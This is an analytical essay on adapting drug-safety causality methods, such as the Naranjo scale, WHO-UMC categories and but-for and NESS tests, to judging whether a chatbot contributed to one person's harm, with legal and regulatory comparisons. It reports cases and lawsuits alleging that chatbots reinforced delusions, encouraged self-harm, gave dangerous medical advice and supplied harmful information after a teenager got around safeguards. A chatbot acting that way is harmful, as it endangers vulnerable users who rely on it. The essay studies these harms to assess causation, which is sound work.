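# Judging whether an AI system contributed to one person's harm: what drug safety methods can and cannot do

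## How drug safety assessors judge a single case

Causality assessment is a structured judgement of how likely it is that a suspected cause contributed to one recorded harm. It developed in pharmacovigilance, the field that monitors drugs for harmful effects, and its best-known questionnaire dates from 1981. The same question now comes up about AI systems. For example, a person has a psychotic episode after weeks of talking to a chatbot, and a doctor, investigator or court has to decide whether the chatbot contributed. Drug safety is an obvious source of methods because its assessors have long had to make such decisions on poor evidence.

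When someone takes a drug and falls ill, the assessor has to judge whether the drug was the cause. People who never took the drug also get the illness, and most people who take it stay well. The assessor has only one case report to go on, with some dates, a diagnosis, a list of other medicines and perhaps a test result. In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981), Naranjo, Busto and colleagues explained why such reports are hard to interpret. The symptoms of a drug reaction are rarely specific to the drug, other possible causes are usually present, and the event often looks just like the disease the patient was taking the drug for.

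Whether an exposure can cause a kind of harm at all (general causation) is easily confused with whether it contributed to a particular person's harm (individual causation). *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) shows why this work matters with the example of the painkiller rofecoxib, which came off the market in 2004 after safety monitoring revealed a raised risk of heart and circulatory problems. That finding is evidence about general causation, but it doesn't show whether rofecoxib contributed to one patient's heart attack, since plenty of people have heart attacks without taking it.

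The evidence divides in roughly the same way. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023) places timing, the effect of stopping and restarting the drug, and other possible explanations at the level of the individual patient, and studies, clusters of cases and comparisons of observed with expected rates at the level of the population. But the division isn't strict. An assessor who has never heard of a drug causing a certain reaction will, reasonably, be slower to blame it in the case at hand, and the scoring systems described below account for this.

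### Why assessors adopted a fixed procedure

Many assessors still grade a drug's role in a case as definite, probable, possible or doubtful, a scale that goes back to a 1966 proposal by Seidl and colleagues. Each grade had a definition, but assessors weighed the evidence by clinical judgment, and in the 1970s researchers began to check how well that worked. Karch and colleagues published "Adverse drug reactions: A matter of opinion" in 1976. The next year, according to Naranjo and colleagues, Koch-Weser, Sellers and Zacest found that clinical pharmacologists frequently disagreed about whether a drug had caused an adverse event.

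More elaborate schemes followed within a few years, but Naranjo's team thought few clinicians used them because they took too long, so the team wrote a short one. Two physicians and four pharmacists first graded 63 published cases using only the conventional definitions, and any two agreed about half the time. Six weeks later they graded the same cases in a new order with the team's ten-question form, spending about 20 minutes on it, and agreement between pairs rose above 80 per cent.

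In *Causality assessment of adverse drug reaction*, Pradhan, Lavallée and colleagues (2023) found 21 such tools, none universally accepted. Reviewers usually sort them into three groups.

In expert judgement, also called global introspection, one assessor or a panel reads all the available information and judges whether the drug caused the harm. Hammad and colleagues report that this is the most common approach, but that similarly trained people often reach different answers with it. Its advantage is that an expert can interpret a record that is too incomplete or unusual to fit a form.

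Algorithms replace the assessor's overall impression with fixed questions. Each answer carries points or leads to the next step in a flowchart, so an outsider can see which answers produced the grade and dispute them.

Bayesian methods estimate the probability that the drug caused the event. They start from how often the drug causes such an event among patients in general and update that figure with the facts of the case. Assessors can use them to weigh several suspected causes at once, but often lack the numbers these methods need.

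### Four terms

Dechallenge means stopping the suspected exposure and watching whether the harm eases. A 2026 case report, *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia*, describes a patient who became psychotic while taking the tuberculosis drug cycloserine and improved after stopping it.

Rechallenge means resuming the exposure, on purpose or by chance, and watching whether the harm returns. In another case report from 2026, *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a patient's depression eased after the patient stopped taking the diabetes drug and came back when the dose went up again. But the drug has a half-life of about a week and the break lasted two weeks, so roughly a quarter of the drug would still have been in the patient's body when they resumed it. The report therefore treats the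 rechallenge as supporting evidence rather than confirmation.

A competing cause is something other than the suspected exposure that could explain the harm by itself. The cycloserine patient was taking other drugs that act on the nervous system, and the doctors could not rule them out.

A confounder is a factor linked to both the exposure and the harm, which can make the two look causally connected. Selvaraj, Chairez and colleagues (2013), in *Use of case reports and the Adverse Event Reporting System*, studied a rare and usually fatal lymphoma in people with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. Crohn's disease is the reason these patients take drugs that suppress the immune system, and it is also a suspected risk factor for the lymphoma. The drugs and the cancer would therefore tend to turn up in the same people even if the drugs were harmless. (Crohn's disease may be a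 competing cause as well. The word "confounder" draws attention to what the disease does to a comparison between people who take the drug and people who don't; "competing cause" refers to a rival explanation inside one case.)

### The Naranjo scale

The 1981 form has ten questions. Some answers add points and a few subtract them. The wording here is slightly simplified, and the points are those that Manjhi and colleagues reproduce.

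| | Question | Yes | No | Not known or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Did the event appear after the patient took the suspected drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Did the reaction ease when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antagonist (a substance that blocks it)? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
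| 5 | Are there other causes that could have produced the reaction on their own? | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| 6 | Did the reaction return when the patient received a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 7 | Did tests find the drug in blood or other fluids at a toxic concentration? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Was the reaction worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Did the patient have a similar reaction to the same or a similar drug in the past? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
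| 10 | Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The highest possible total is 13 and the lowest is −4. The cut-offs, as *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) sets them out, are these:

| Total | Grade |
|---|---|
| 9 or more | Definite |
| 5 to 8 | Probable |
| 1 to 4 | Possible |
| 0 or below | Doubtful |

An invented case shows the arithmetic. A woman with a bladder infection starts an antibiotic and switches to a new washing powder in the same week. On the fifth day of treatment she develops a widespread itchy rash. Her doctor examines and records the rash and stops the drug, and the rash clears within a week. Medical journals have long described rashes from this antibiotic. The woman has never taken it or a similar drug before. Nobody measures the level of the drug in her blood, changes the dose, gives her a placebo or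 tries the drug again.

The case scores 1 point for the earlier reports (question 1), 2 for the timing (question 2), 1 for the improvement after stopping the antibiotic (question 3) and 1 for the doctor's examination (question 10). It loses 1 point on question 5 because the washing powder alone could have caused such a rash. The other questions score 0, so the total is 4, which is rated "possible".

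Now suppose the assessor calls the woman and learns that she kept using the same powder while the rash cleared, and has used it ever since without trouble. The powder no longer seems a likely cause, so the answer to question 5 changes from yes to no. The score for that question rises from −1 to +2 and the total from 4 to 7, which is graded "probable". Two years later another doctor, who has not seen the notes, prescribes the same antibiotic, and the rash returns within a day. This accidental rechallenge adds 2 points under question 4, which brings the total to 9 and the grade to "definite".

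A single answer can matter that much in real cases too. The cycloserine psychosis scored 4, with a point off for the other drugs. According to the case report, a "no" to question 5 would have made it 7. An assessor can also reach a higher grade by asking less. In the invented case, an assessor who had never asked about other causes, and had honestly put "not known", would have scored the case 5 and graded it "probable" straight away. That is one grade higher than the result for the colleague who asked and heard about the washing powder.

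The form is easy to score incorrectly because "no" and "not known" score the same on six of the questions but differently on the other four. If nobody gave the drug a second time, the right answer to question 4 is "not applicable", which scores 0. An assessor who reads the question literally and answers "no" subtracts a point for a test that never happened. Similarly, an assessor who answers "no" to question 6 when the patient never received a placebo adds a point by mistake.

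The grades are also defined in words, and these definitions do not always match the points. In the 1981 paper, a definite reaction follows the drug after a reasonable interval (or comes with a toxic level of the drug in the body), fits a recognised response to the drug, improves on withdrawal and reappears on re-exposure. A probable reaction lacks the re-exposure, but the patient's known condition cannot reasonably explain it. A possible reaction follows the drug in time and may fit a recognised pattern, though the patient's disease could explain it. A doubtful reaction is likely due to something else. The written definition of "definite" therefore requires re-exposure, but a reaction can score the 9 points needed for that grade without it if the reaction is well documented, comes with a toxic blood level, is clearly linked to dose, is objectively confirmed, improves on stopping the drug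 and has no competing cause.

A report so thin that the assessor must answer "not known" to all ten questions scores 0, which counts as "doubtful". The same label therefore covers cases in which the drug probably did not cause the harm and cases with too little information to judge.

When a patient has taken several drugs, Naranjo and colleagues advise scoring each one separately and treating the highest-scoring one as the most likely cause. This takes a lot of work. For *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), which tested AI software on the task, a junior assessor scored 215 reports by hand, making 1,562 separate assessments. A senior expert reviewed them all. The agreed Naranjo scores became the standard for judging the software, which shows that researchers still use the scale as a reference after 45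 years.

### The WHO-UMC categories

The other widely used tool is the WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, its collaborating centre for drug monitoring. The assessor picks whichever of six categories fits best, using written criteria rather than points. Reviewers therefore class it as expert judgement, even though the criteria cover much the same ground as Naranjo's questions. Manjhi and colleagues list the categories as follows.

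| Category | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; disease or other drugs cannot explain the event; plausible response to withdrawal; the event is an objective and specific disorder or a recognised drug effect; satisfactory rechallenge, if necessary |
| Probable or likely | Reasonable timing; disease or other drugs are unlikely to explain the event; clinically reasonable response to withdrawal; no need for rechallenge |
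| Possible | Reasonable timing; disease or other drugs could also explain the event; information on withdrawal may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a connection improbable, though not impossible; disease or other drugs offer plausible explanations |
| Conditional or unclassified | An event has occurred, but a proper assessment needs more data, or the assessor is still examining additional data |
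| Unassessable or unclassifiable | A report suggests a reaction, but the information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement or verify it |

In practice, assessors consider timing first, according to *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization*, a critique of a related scheme for vaccines. If the time between taking the drug and the event makes a connection improbable, they call the case "unlikely". If the timing is reasonable, they choose between "possible" and "probable" depending on whether something else could explain the event.

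The case of the woman with the rash starts at "possible" here too, and moves to "probable" after the telephone call. Her second rash would move it to "certain" only if the assessor also accepted that an itchy rash is specific enough to count as a definite medical disorder. The last two categories, which have no counterpart on the Naranjo scale, let an assessor say that the record cannot support a judgement, or cannot support one yet, without saying that the drug was probably not involved.

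"Possible" is a very broad category in both systems. Selvaraj and colleagues applied the Naranjo scale, the WHO-UMC categories and a third tool, by Kramer and colleagues, to 37 cases of the lymphoma in Crohn's patients. The first two rated every drug "possible", including both infliximab, which already carried a prominent official warning about this cancer, and ordinary antibiotics. Lymphoma does not go away when a patient stops a drug, so dechallenge and rechallenge could not help distinguish between the drugs. Kramer's tool did slightly better. It rated the antibiotics "unlikely", mainly because doctors had used them for many years without anyone connecting them to lymphoma.

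### AI harm has no comparable grade

Several public databases now collect reports of harm involving AI systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how these databases define what they collect. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms in which an AI system is "implicated", while the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, covers events in which a system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. These definitions determine whether a case is included, but don't indicate how likely it is that the system contributed to the harm.

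In *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), the OECD monitor labels one news article about users with delusions and paranoia an "incident", on the grounds that the chatbot's responses "directly contribute" to the harm. It labels another article a "hazard" because that article describes a plausible risk rather than harm that has happened. A drug safety assessor would want to know how anyone established that the chatbot contributed.

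News reports supply much of the evidence about harm linked to AI systems, but they are seldom enough to establish that a system contributed to it. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 articles covering 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with complete coding, 33 used "alleged" as their main causal term, and only one cited police or medical documents.

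A non-exhaustive search in late 2026 found no published scale for grading how likely it is that an AI system contributed to one person's harm, though it found several things that come close. One classification scheme for AI incidents, which Sidhu and colleagues describe, marks each label for a technical failure as "known" or "potential". This grades certainty about what went wrong inside the system, but a system can malfunction without hurting anyone. The OECD's reporting framework has a question about whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, which covers the kind of role but not how sure anyone is of it. The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose lets reporters mark dates and numbers of victims as known, estimated or unknown. It also has a box for describing suspected contributing factors and a list of such factors to tick, but reporters are not asked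 how likely it is that a given factor contributed.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) has tiers of confidence, including one for declining to give an estimate. The tiers apply to totals, such as the number of harmful conversations in a year.

Psychiatrists have so far been more interested in what part the chatbot played than in how certain it is that the chatbot contributed. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) sorted 28 patients by whether the chatbot had set off new symptoms, made existing ones worse, helped to develop a harmful story or become the object of a delusion. They classed 18 as cases where the chatbot made existing symptoms worse, a role they call "amplifier". The scheme does not record how confident the raters were that the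 chatbot contributed, and the researchers note that nobody has clinically validated it. *Digital Adverse Events*, a 2026 preprint, proposes five ways of classifying bad outcomes that follow the use of chatbots and other digital systems, but deliberately leaves open whether the systems caused them.

Other researchers want to borrow from drug safety directly. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in Britain report suspected drug reactions, to mental health harms from AI. That would bring in more reports, but someone would still have to assess them. A summary by the French research centre CRESS, *Algorithmovigilance lessons from pharmacovigilance*, lists causality assessment itself among five principles that healthcare could apply to AI.

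Medical devices are the products most similar to AI systems that already have a working scale for judging causation. Biotech Spain's *Safety reporting for clinical investigations under the MDR* outlines the European guidance for clinical investigations of devices, which sorts serious adverse events into "not related", "possible", "probable" and "causal relationship". The guidance was written for sponsors running a study, who know what the participants received and can follow them up, but a person who talks to a general-purpose chatbot at home is not in a study.

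For now, clinicians use prose to record their judgement of whether an AI system contributed to a patient's harm. The 2026 case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concludes that the chatbot was not the primary cause of the psychosis but "one of several interacting factors". That may well be right, but a second psychiatrist reading the same notes would have no agreed way to decide whether the chatbot's contribution was possible or probable, or which fact in the record would change that rating.

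## What it means to say that an AI system contributed

A doctor may list a chatbot among the factors in a patient's illness without saying how the illness would have differed if the patient had not used it. The usual way to make the claim precise is the but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause if the harm would not have happened as it did without that factor. Lawyers use this test explicitly, and drug safety assessors use it too, though usually not by name. When assessors ask whether something else could explain a rash, they are asking nearly the same question as whether the rash would have appeared without the drug.

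In an invented case, a man of 70 takes a blood thinner because an irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. He asks a chatbot whether he still needs the drug now that he feels well, and the chatbot wrongly answers that he can stop. He stops, and two weeks later he has a stroke. To apply the but-for test, an assessor has to imagine the same two weeks without that answer. If the man would have kept taking the drug and would not have had the stroke, the answer was a cause of it. Nobody can observe those other two weeks, so the conclusion is always a judgement about what was likely.

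To apply the but-for test, the assessor also has to decide how much of the person's AI use to imagine removed. This hardly matters for a man who asked one question. If someone has talked to a chatbot every night for months, though, removing a single message may change nothing, while removing the whole history changes how that person spent those months. Sidhu and colleagues list the question of when a single AI incident begins and ends as an open problem, and the assessor has to settle it for the case at hand before the test can begin.

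How strictly an assessor reads the words "as it did" also matters. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which is meant to help companies decide when to report serious incidents, has a similar phrase, "the harm in its concrete form". If an assessor reads such a phrase very strictly, anything that shifted the stroke by a minute, such as traffic on the way home, counts as a cause of it. A very loose reading would mean that nothing ever causes a death, because everyone dies eventually. A workable reading falls between the two and describes the harm in the detail the injured person would care about. For the man with the blood thinner, that is probably whether he had a disabling stroke that month.

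### When two causes would each have been enough

Suppose the man's brother gave him the same bad advice as the chatbot on the same evening, and that either piece of advice would have persuaded him by itself. He would still have stopped the drug if he had received only one of them. By the but-for test, neither piece of advice was a cause of the stroke, which is absurd, because he stopped the drug on that advice.

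The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré laid the basis for a fix in the 1950s, and the American legal scholar Richard Wright later developed it and named it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and were together enough to produce the harm, and if the set would not be enough without that factor. One such set contains the chatbot's answer, the man's trust in it, his heart condition and the fact that nobody corrected him in time, but not the brother's advice. Without the chatbot's answer, the rest of the set is not enough to make him stop the drug, so the answer was a cause. The same reasoning, with the brother's advice in place of the chatbot's answer, shows that the advice was also a cause.

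The repair also helps when a second cause arrives too late. Suppose the brother doesn't telephone until two days after the man has stopped. Under the but-for test, the chatbot may still not count as a cause, since the man would have stopped on his brother's advice anyway and had his stroke at much the same time. But the chatbot's answer belongs to a set of conditions that explains why he stopped, and the call doesn't, because it had not happened yet. The defence that a person would have found the same thing with a search engine has the same problem, because a search the person never made was not among the conditions present.

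The but-for test is still useful in such cases. An engineer deciding whether to change the chatbot wants to know whether the change would have saved this man. It wouldn't have if his brother was about to tell him the same thing. An assessor can reasonably record both answers.

The NESS test requires knowing which conditions were together sufficient for the harm, and nobody can list those conditions with much confidence when the harm involves a human decision. The test also sets no minimum size for a contribution. If a thousand strangers each post one cruel comment about a person, each comment may be a necessary element of some sufficient set, although few people would call any single comment a cause worth recording. Coroners and courts therefore set a threshold for how large a contribution must be.

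### From the output to the harm

A drug usually causes harm by acting on the body, whatever the patient thinks of it. Sometimes the patient's own choices are also part of how the harm comes about, as with certain drugs for Parkinson's disease that can bring on compulsive gambling. Harm from a chatbot normally involves the person's choices, because text does not act directly on the body. The output has to change what the person believes or decides, the belief or decision has to lead to an act, and the act has to produce the harm.

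output → belief or decision → act → harm

Each arrow is a separate causal claim with its own evidence.

| Link | Question in the stroke case | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Output to belief | Would he have thought it safe to stop without the chatbot's answer? | The conversation; what he told his family; any earlier doubts about the drug |
| Belief to act | Would he have stopped without that belief? | Pharmacy records; other reasons for stopping, such as cost or bleeding |
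| Act to harm | Would he have had the stroke if he had kept taking the drug? | The type of stroke; trials of how far the drug lowers the risk |

The last link is ordinary medicine, and a drug safety assessor could judge it much as they would any other change in treatment. Judging the first link requires a record of the conversation and some idea of how people respond to advice. One expert is unlikely to be equally good at judging both, and a single overall grade doesn't show which link the assessor was worried about.

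Say an assessor puts the chance that each link holds at 80, 80 and 60 per cent. If the links are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds tells the assessor nothing about the others, the chance that all three hold is the product:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.384

The chain as a whole probably fails, even though each link is more likely than not to hold. An assessor who finds each link "probable" therefore makes an arithmetic mistake by rating the whole chain "probable".

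Independence is often wrong, though. The general rule is

P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

and the middle term may be a good deal higher than 80 per cent. Imagine that the only evidence for the first two links is the account of the man's wife. If she remembers correctly, the chatbot persuaded him and he stopped for that reason, so both links hold. If she is mistaken, neither does. The assessor thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she is right. The first two links then stand or fall together, and the chance for the chain is 0.8 × 1 × 0.6, or 48 per cent.

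Uncertainty about dates can have the opposite effect on the figure. If the man stopped the drug weeks before he asked the chatbot, the first link fails because the chatbot can't have prompted him to stop, but the long gap without protection strengthens the last link, that stopping caused the stroke. If he stopped only the day before his stroke, the chatbot may well have prompted him, but a single missed dose is a poor explanation for the stroke. Dates that make one link more likely make the other less likely, so multiplying the separate estimates gives too high an answer.

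If an assessor estimates the three links at 80, 80 and 60 per cent but doesn't know how they depend on one another, the chance that all three hold could be anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent. The upper limit is the estimate for the least likely link. The lower limit assumes that no two links ever fail in the same case, so that the chances of failure (20, 20 and 40 per cent) add up to 80 per cent. Multiplying the estimates is therefore a useful check on optimism, but an assessor who reports the result, 38 per cent, as the chance that all three hold is claiming to know more than they do.

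Even a correct figure for the chain can differ from the chance that the chatbot contributed. The figure is too low if the conversation may also have done harm by another route, such as by keeping the man awake night after night. Every link may also hold without the output making any difference. Suppose a chatbot sends a woman to one clinic rather than another, and the clinic prescribes a drug that makes her ill. She would not have gone there without the chatbot, and she would not have fallen ill without that clinic's prescription. But if the other clinic would have prescribed the same drug, she would have fallen ill anyway. So after judging the links, an assessor should ask directly whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot's output.

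### The roles a system can play

An AI system can start a harm, worsen one that had already begun, shape the form it takes, provide the means, delay help, or fail to intervene. One case may involve several of these roles, which are worth separating because each calls for a different comparison.

When an AI system starts a harm, we compare what happened with a case in which the person stays well. Examples include the man with the blood thinner and a patient in one of the European Commission's illustrations, whose doctor chooses the wrong treatment because an AI system has misread a scan.

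To judge whether an AI system worsened an illness, an assessor compares what happened with how the illness would have progressed without the system. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* summarises a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who told ChatGPT about his delusions. He alleges that the chatbot deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Only the extra harm is in dispute, so an assessor would want to know how ill he was before the conversations and where the episode was heading, but would not need to show that ChatGPT caused his bipolar disorder. Most of the patients whom Bergson and colleagues studied fell into a similar category, so worsening an existing illness may well be the most common role of AI systems in psychiatric cases.

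Form and means are harder to judge. Someone on the edge of psychosis may believe that a chatbot is a trapped spirit, when without the chatbot they might have believed that their neighbours were spying on them. The chatbot then accounts for the content of the delusion, but not for the psychosis. Whether that matters depends on what the delusion led to. If the person gives up a job to free the spirit, they have suffered a harm that a belief about the neighbours might not have caused.

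When an AI system may have contributed by providing the means of harm, an assessor asks whether the person would have come to harm if the system had refused to give the information. The assessor needs evidence to claim that this person would have found it elsewhere that day. The person might have looked elsewhere at once, waited, or talked to someone.

When an AI system may have harmed someone by delaying their care, an assessor has to make two comparisons. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit in which a pastor alleges that dangerous and inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT caused him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. An assessor would have to judge whether he would have gone to a doctor sooner without the advice and, if so, whether treatment then would have prevented the embolism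 or made it less severe. The second judgment depends partly on the disease, because a week's delay matters much more in some diseases than in others.

### Failing to intervene

Drug safety has little experience with harm from something that did not happen. The nearest equivalent is a drug that fails to work, such as a vaccine that leaves someone unprotected. The comparison is fairly clear in that case because the vaccine's intended effect is known. It is much less clear what a general-purpose chatbot is supposed to do when a user is in danger. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reports a suit in which a parent alleges that OpenAI's chatbot did not do enough to prevent their child's death by suicide. That allegation cannot be assessed until someone specifies what the chatbot's behaviour should be compared with.

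In another invented case, a woman who lives alone tells a chatbot late at night that she is in despair. The chatbot replies kindly for an hour but never suggests that she contact anyone. She harms herself before morning and survives. Suppose we somehow knew the chance of self-harm that night for a large group of women exactly like her, under four conditions.

| Condition | Chance of self-harm that night |
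|---|---|
| The chatbot as it was | 10% |
| No chatbot | 12% |
| A safer version that recognises the danger and urges her to call a crisis line | 6% |
| A friend on the telephone | 2% |

The system was slightly protective compared with no chatbot, but it left her at greater risk than the safer version would have. If the safer version harms nobody who would otherwise have been safe, it would have spared about four of every ten women who harmed themselves. The system therefore made a real contribution to harm across the group, but for any one of these women, the safer version probably wouldn't have helped. A friend would have spared eight of the ten. Whether the chatbot probably made a difference to her therefore depends on which row of the table the assessor uses for comparison.

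None of these comparisons is correct in every case. Comparing with no chatbot suits someone who wants to know whether the product's existence made things worse, but the meaning of that comparison depends on what the woman would have done with the hour. If she would have called her sister, the chatbot took the place of help, and the case belongs with delay. A safer version is the natural comparison for an engineer or a regulator, provided that version was feasible at the time and not just imagined by an expert afterwards. The comparison with a person is strongest when the company has offered its product as a companion or counsellor. It can also be unfair, because people can use a chatbot at two in the morning, when most of their friends are asleep.

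Two assessors can agree on every fact of a case and still grade it differently because they are comparing what the system did with different alternatives. An assessor who writes that a system "failed to intervene" should therefore name the alternative in the same sentence.

### What official bodies ask

Official bodies differ on what counts as a contribution and on how sure someone has to be of it.

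Article 73 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The European Commission's draft guidance applies a but-for test. An incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm, in the form it took, would not have occurred without it, and it is enough for the provider to find this likely. Indirect effects count, so a system that misled a doctor can still be a cause of harm that resulted from the doctor's decision. However, the harm must arise from the system's intended use or from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

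The draft also contains an answer to the problem of comparison, perhaps without its drafters having meant to give one. What the assessor takes away is the incident or malfunction, and the system itself stays in place. The drafters describe incidents and malfunctions mainly as departures from planned, intended or documented performance. The comparison is therefore with the same system working as its provider meant it to. That suits a scanner that misreads an image. It suits a chatbot badly, because one that its makers built to be agreeable, and that is agreeable to a person in despair, may not have malfunctioned at all. ("Unexpected system behaviour" is among the draft's examples, and it might cover some of these cases.)

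The OECD's reporting framework is looser, since a reporter can tick "contributing factor" on no more than a suspicion.

English coroners investigate deaths that are violent, unnatural or unexplained. They may record that something contributed to a death if, on the balance of probabilities, it did so more than minimally, negligibly or trivially. The law forbids them to word their findings in a way that decides anyone's civil liability. Their task is close to causality assessment because they can find that something contributed to a death without finding that anyone is to blame.

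In American civil suits, the plaintiff must usually prove that causation is more likely than not, but states define causation differently. Many use the phrase "substantial factor". Under California's standard jury instruction, this is a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. The instruction normally also requires that the harm would not have happened without the conduct (the but-for test), but judges leave this out when two independent causes would each have been enough to cause the harm. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, abandoned "substantial factor" in 2010 because it had caused confusion, and now recommends the but-for test with a separate rule for multiple sufficient causes.

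| Test | What has to be true | How sure one must be |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission draft | The harm in its concrete form would not have occurred without the incident or malfunction; indirect effects count | Likely |
| OECD reporting framework | The system was a direct cause or a contributing factor | Not specified |
| English coroner | The factor contributed more than minimally | More likely than not |
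| "Substantial factor" in California | The factor was more than remote or trivial and, in most cases, the harm would not have occurred without it | More likely than not |

The middle column is about the size or kind of the contribution, and the right-hand column is about certainty. People often confuse the two. "More than minimal" is a low threshold for size, but a coroner must still find that the contribution probably happened. The Naranjo grades measure only certainty, so "possible" on that scale means the drug may have caused the reaction, not that it caused a small part of it.

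These tests give different results in the stroke case. If the man's brother gave him the same advice on the same evening, a literal reading of the Commission's wording clears the chatbot, but a coroner or a Californian jury could still find that it contributed. If there was no brother and the assessor puts the probability of the whole chain at 38 per cent, a coroner could not record the chatbot's answer as a contribution and the man should lose in court. A European provider might still have to report the case if the law classed its system as high-risk. The drafters explain "likely" as both "reasonably likely" and "more probable", and a cautious provider would choose the lower of these two bars. The provider would ordinarily have to report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or 10 if someone had died, though the first report could be incomplete.

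This is still largely theoretical. The European Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025, and no final version seems to have appeared. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has also changed the timetable of the AI Act. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for high-risk uses that the Act lists now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate start on 2 August 2028.

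Article 73 is not among the postponed provisions that Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the amended Act, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU has deferred the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The reporting duty therefore seems to bind nobody until December 2027, though this is an inference from reading the provisions together.

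A general-purpose chatbot would often fall outside the high-risk category. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents under Article 55, which the Commission's draft on Article 73 expressly leaves aside. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing. Providers therefore have less reason to hold back doubtful cases, and a report is not a finding that the model contributed.

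### The death of Luca Cella Walker

Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire in England, died by suicide after asking ChatGPT for harmful information. An inquest into his death took place in March 2026. The OECD's incident monitor lists the case as *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice*. According to the entry's software-written summary, the system's failure to keep the information from him "directly contributed to his death". A notice on the page warns readers not to report its contents as the official views of the OECD.

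The entry includes an explanation, also machine-written, of how the software reached this result. According to the explanation, the death "directly followed the use of the AI system, establishing a causal link". This argument rests on timing alone, which makes a case no more than "possible" on the Naranjo scale. The explanation does not address what Luca would have done if ChatGPT had refused, his state of mind before he asked, or other influences on him, and it cites no finding by the coroner. The word "directly" is also doubtful, because a person's decision and act came between the text and the death.

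In the terms used above, the summary combines two roles, supplying means and failing to intervene. The implied comparison is with a safer version that would have withheld the information. Luca had got around the chatbot's safeguards, so under the Commission's draft a provider would also have to ask whether that kind of misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and it may well have been. The summary may still be right, but the explanation printed beneath it doesn't support it.

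A coroner would need to hear evidence on those missing points before recording that ChatGPT had contributed. A conclusion of suicide establishes that the person ended their own life and meant to, but leaves open what influenced them. Coroners do record contributing factors when the evidence allows it. Leigh Day, the law firm that represented Arthur Soames's family, reports that the inquest into his death found that gambling disorder and failings in mental health care had contributed.

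The closest precedent for a chatbot case is probably the 2022 inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had viewed thousands of posts about self-harm and suicide on social media. The coroner ruled that the material "was not safe", as quoted by the Children's Commissioner for England, and found that it had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. The inquest had a detailed record of what she had seen, and the coroner named both her depression and the effects of online content.

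### Where the lawsuits stand

A court judgment would be the most thorough test of whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death, because both sides could call experts and question each other's. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* looked likely to produce one. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide because of his conversations with its chatbots. In 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. Courts take a plaintiff's allegations as true at that stage, so her ruling did not decide whether the chatbots contributed to his death.

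The case ended without such a finding. The parties agreed in principle to settle, and the judge confirmed the dismissal in an order of 7 January 2026, according to Legal Newsline. The parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). In late February, the settlement was still pending amid a dispute over lawyers' fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

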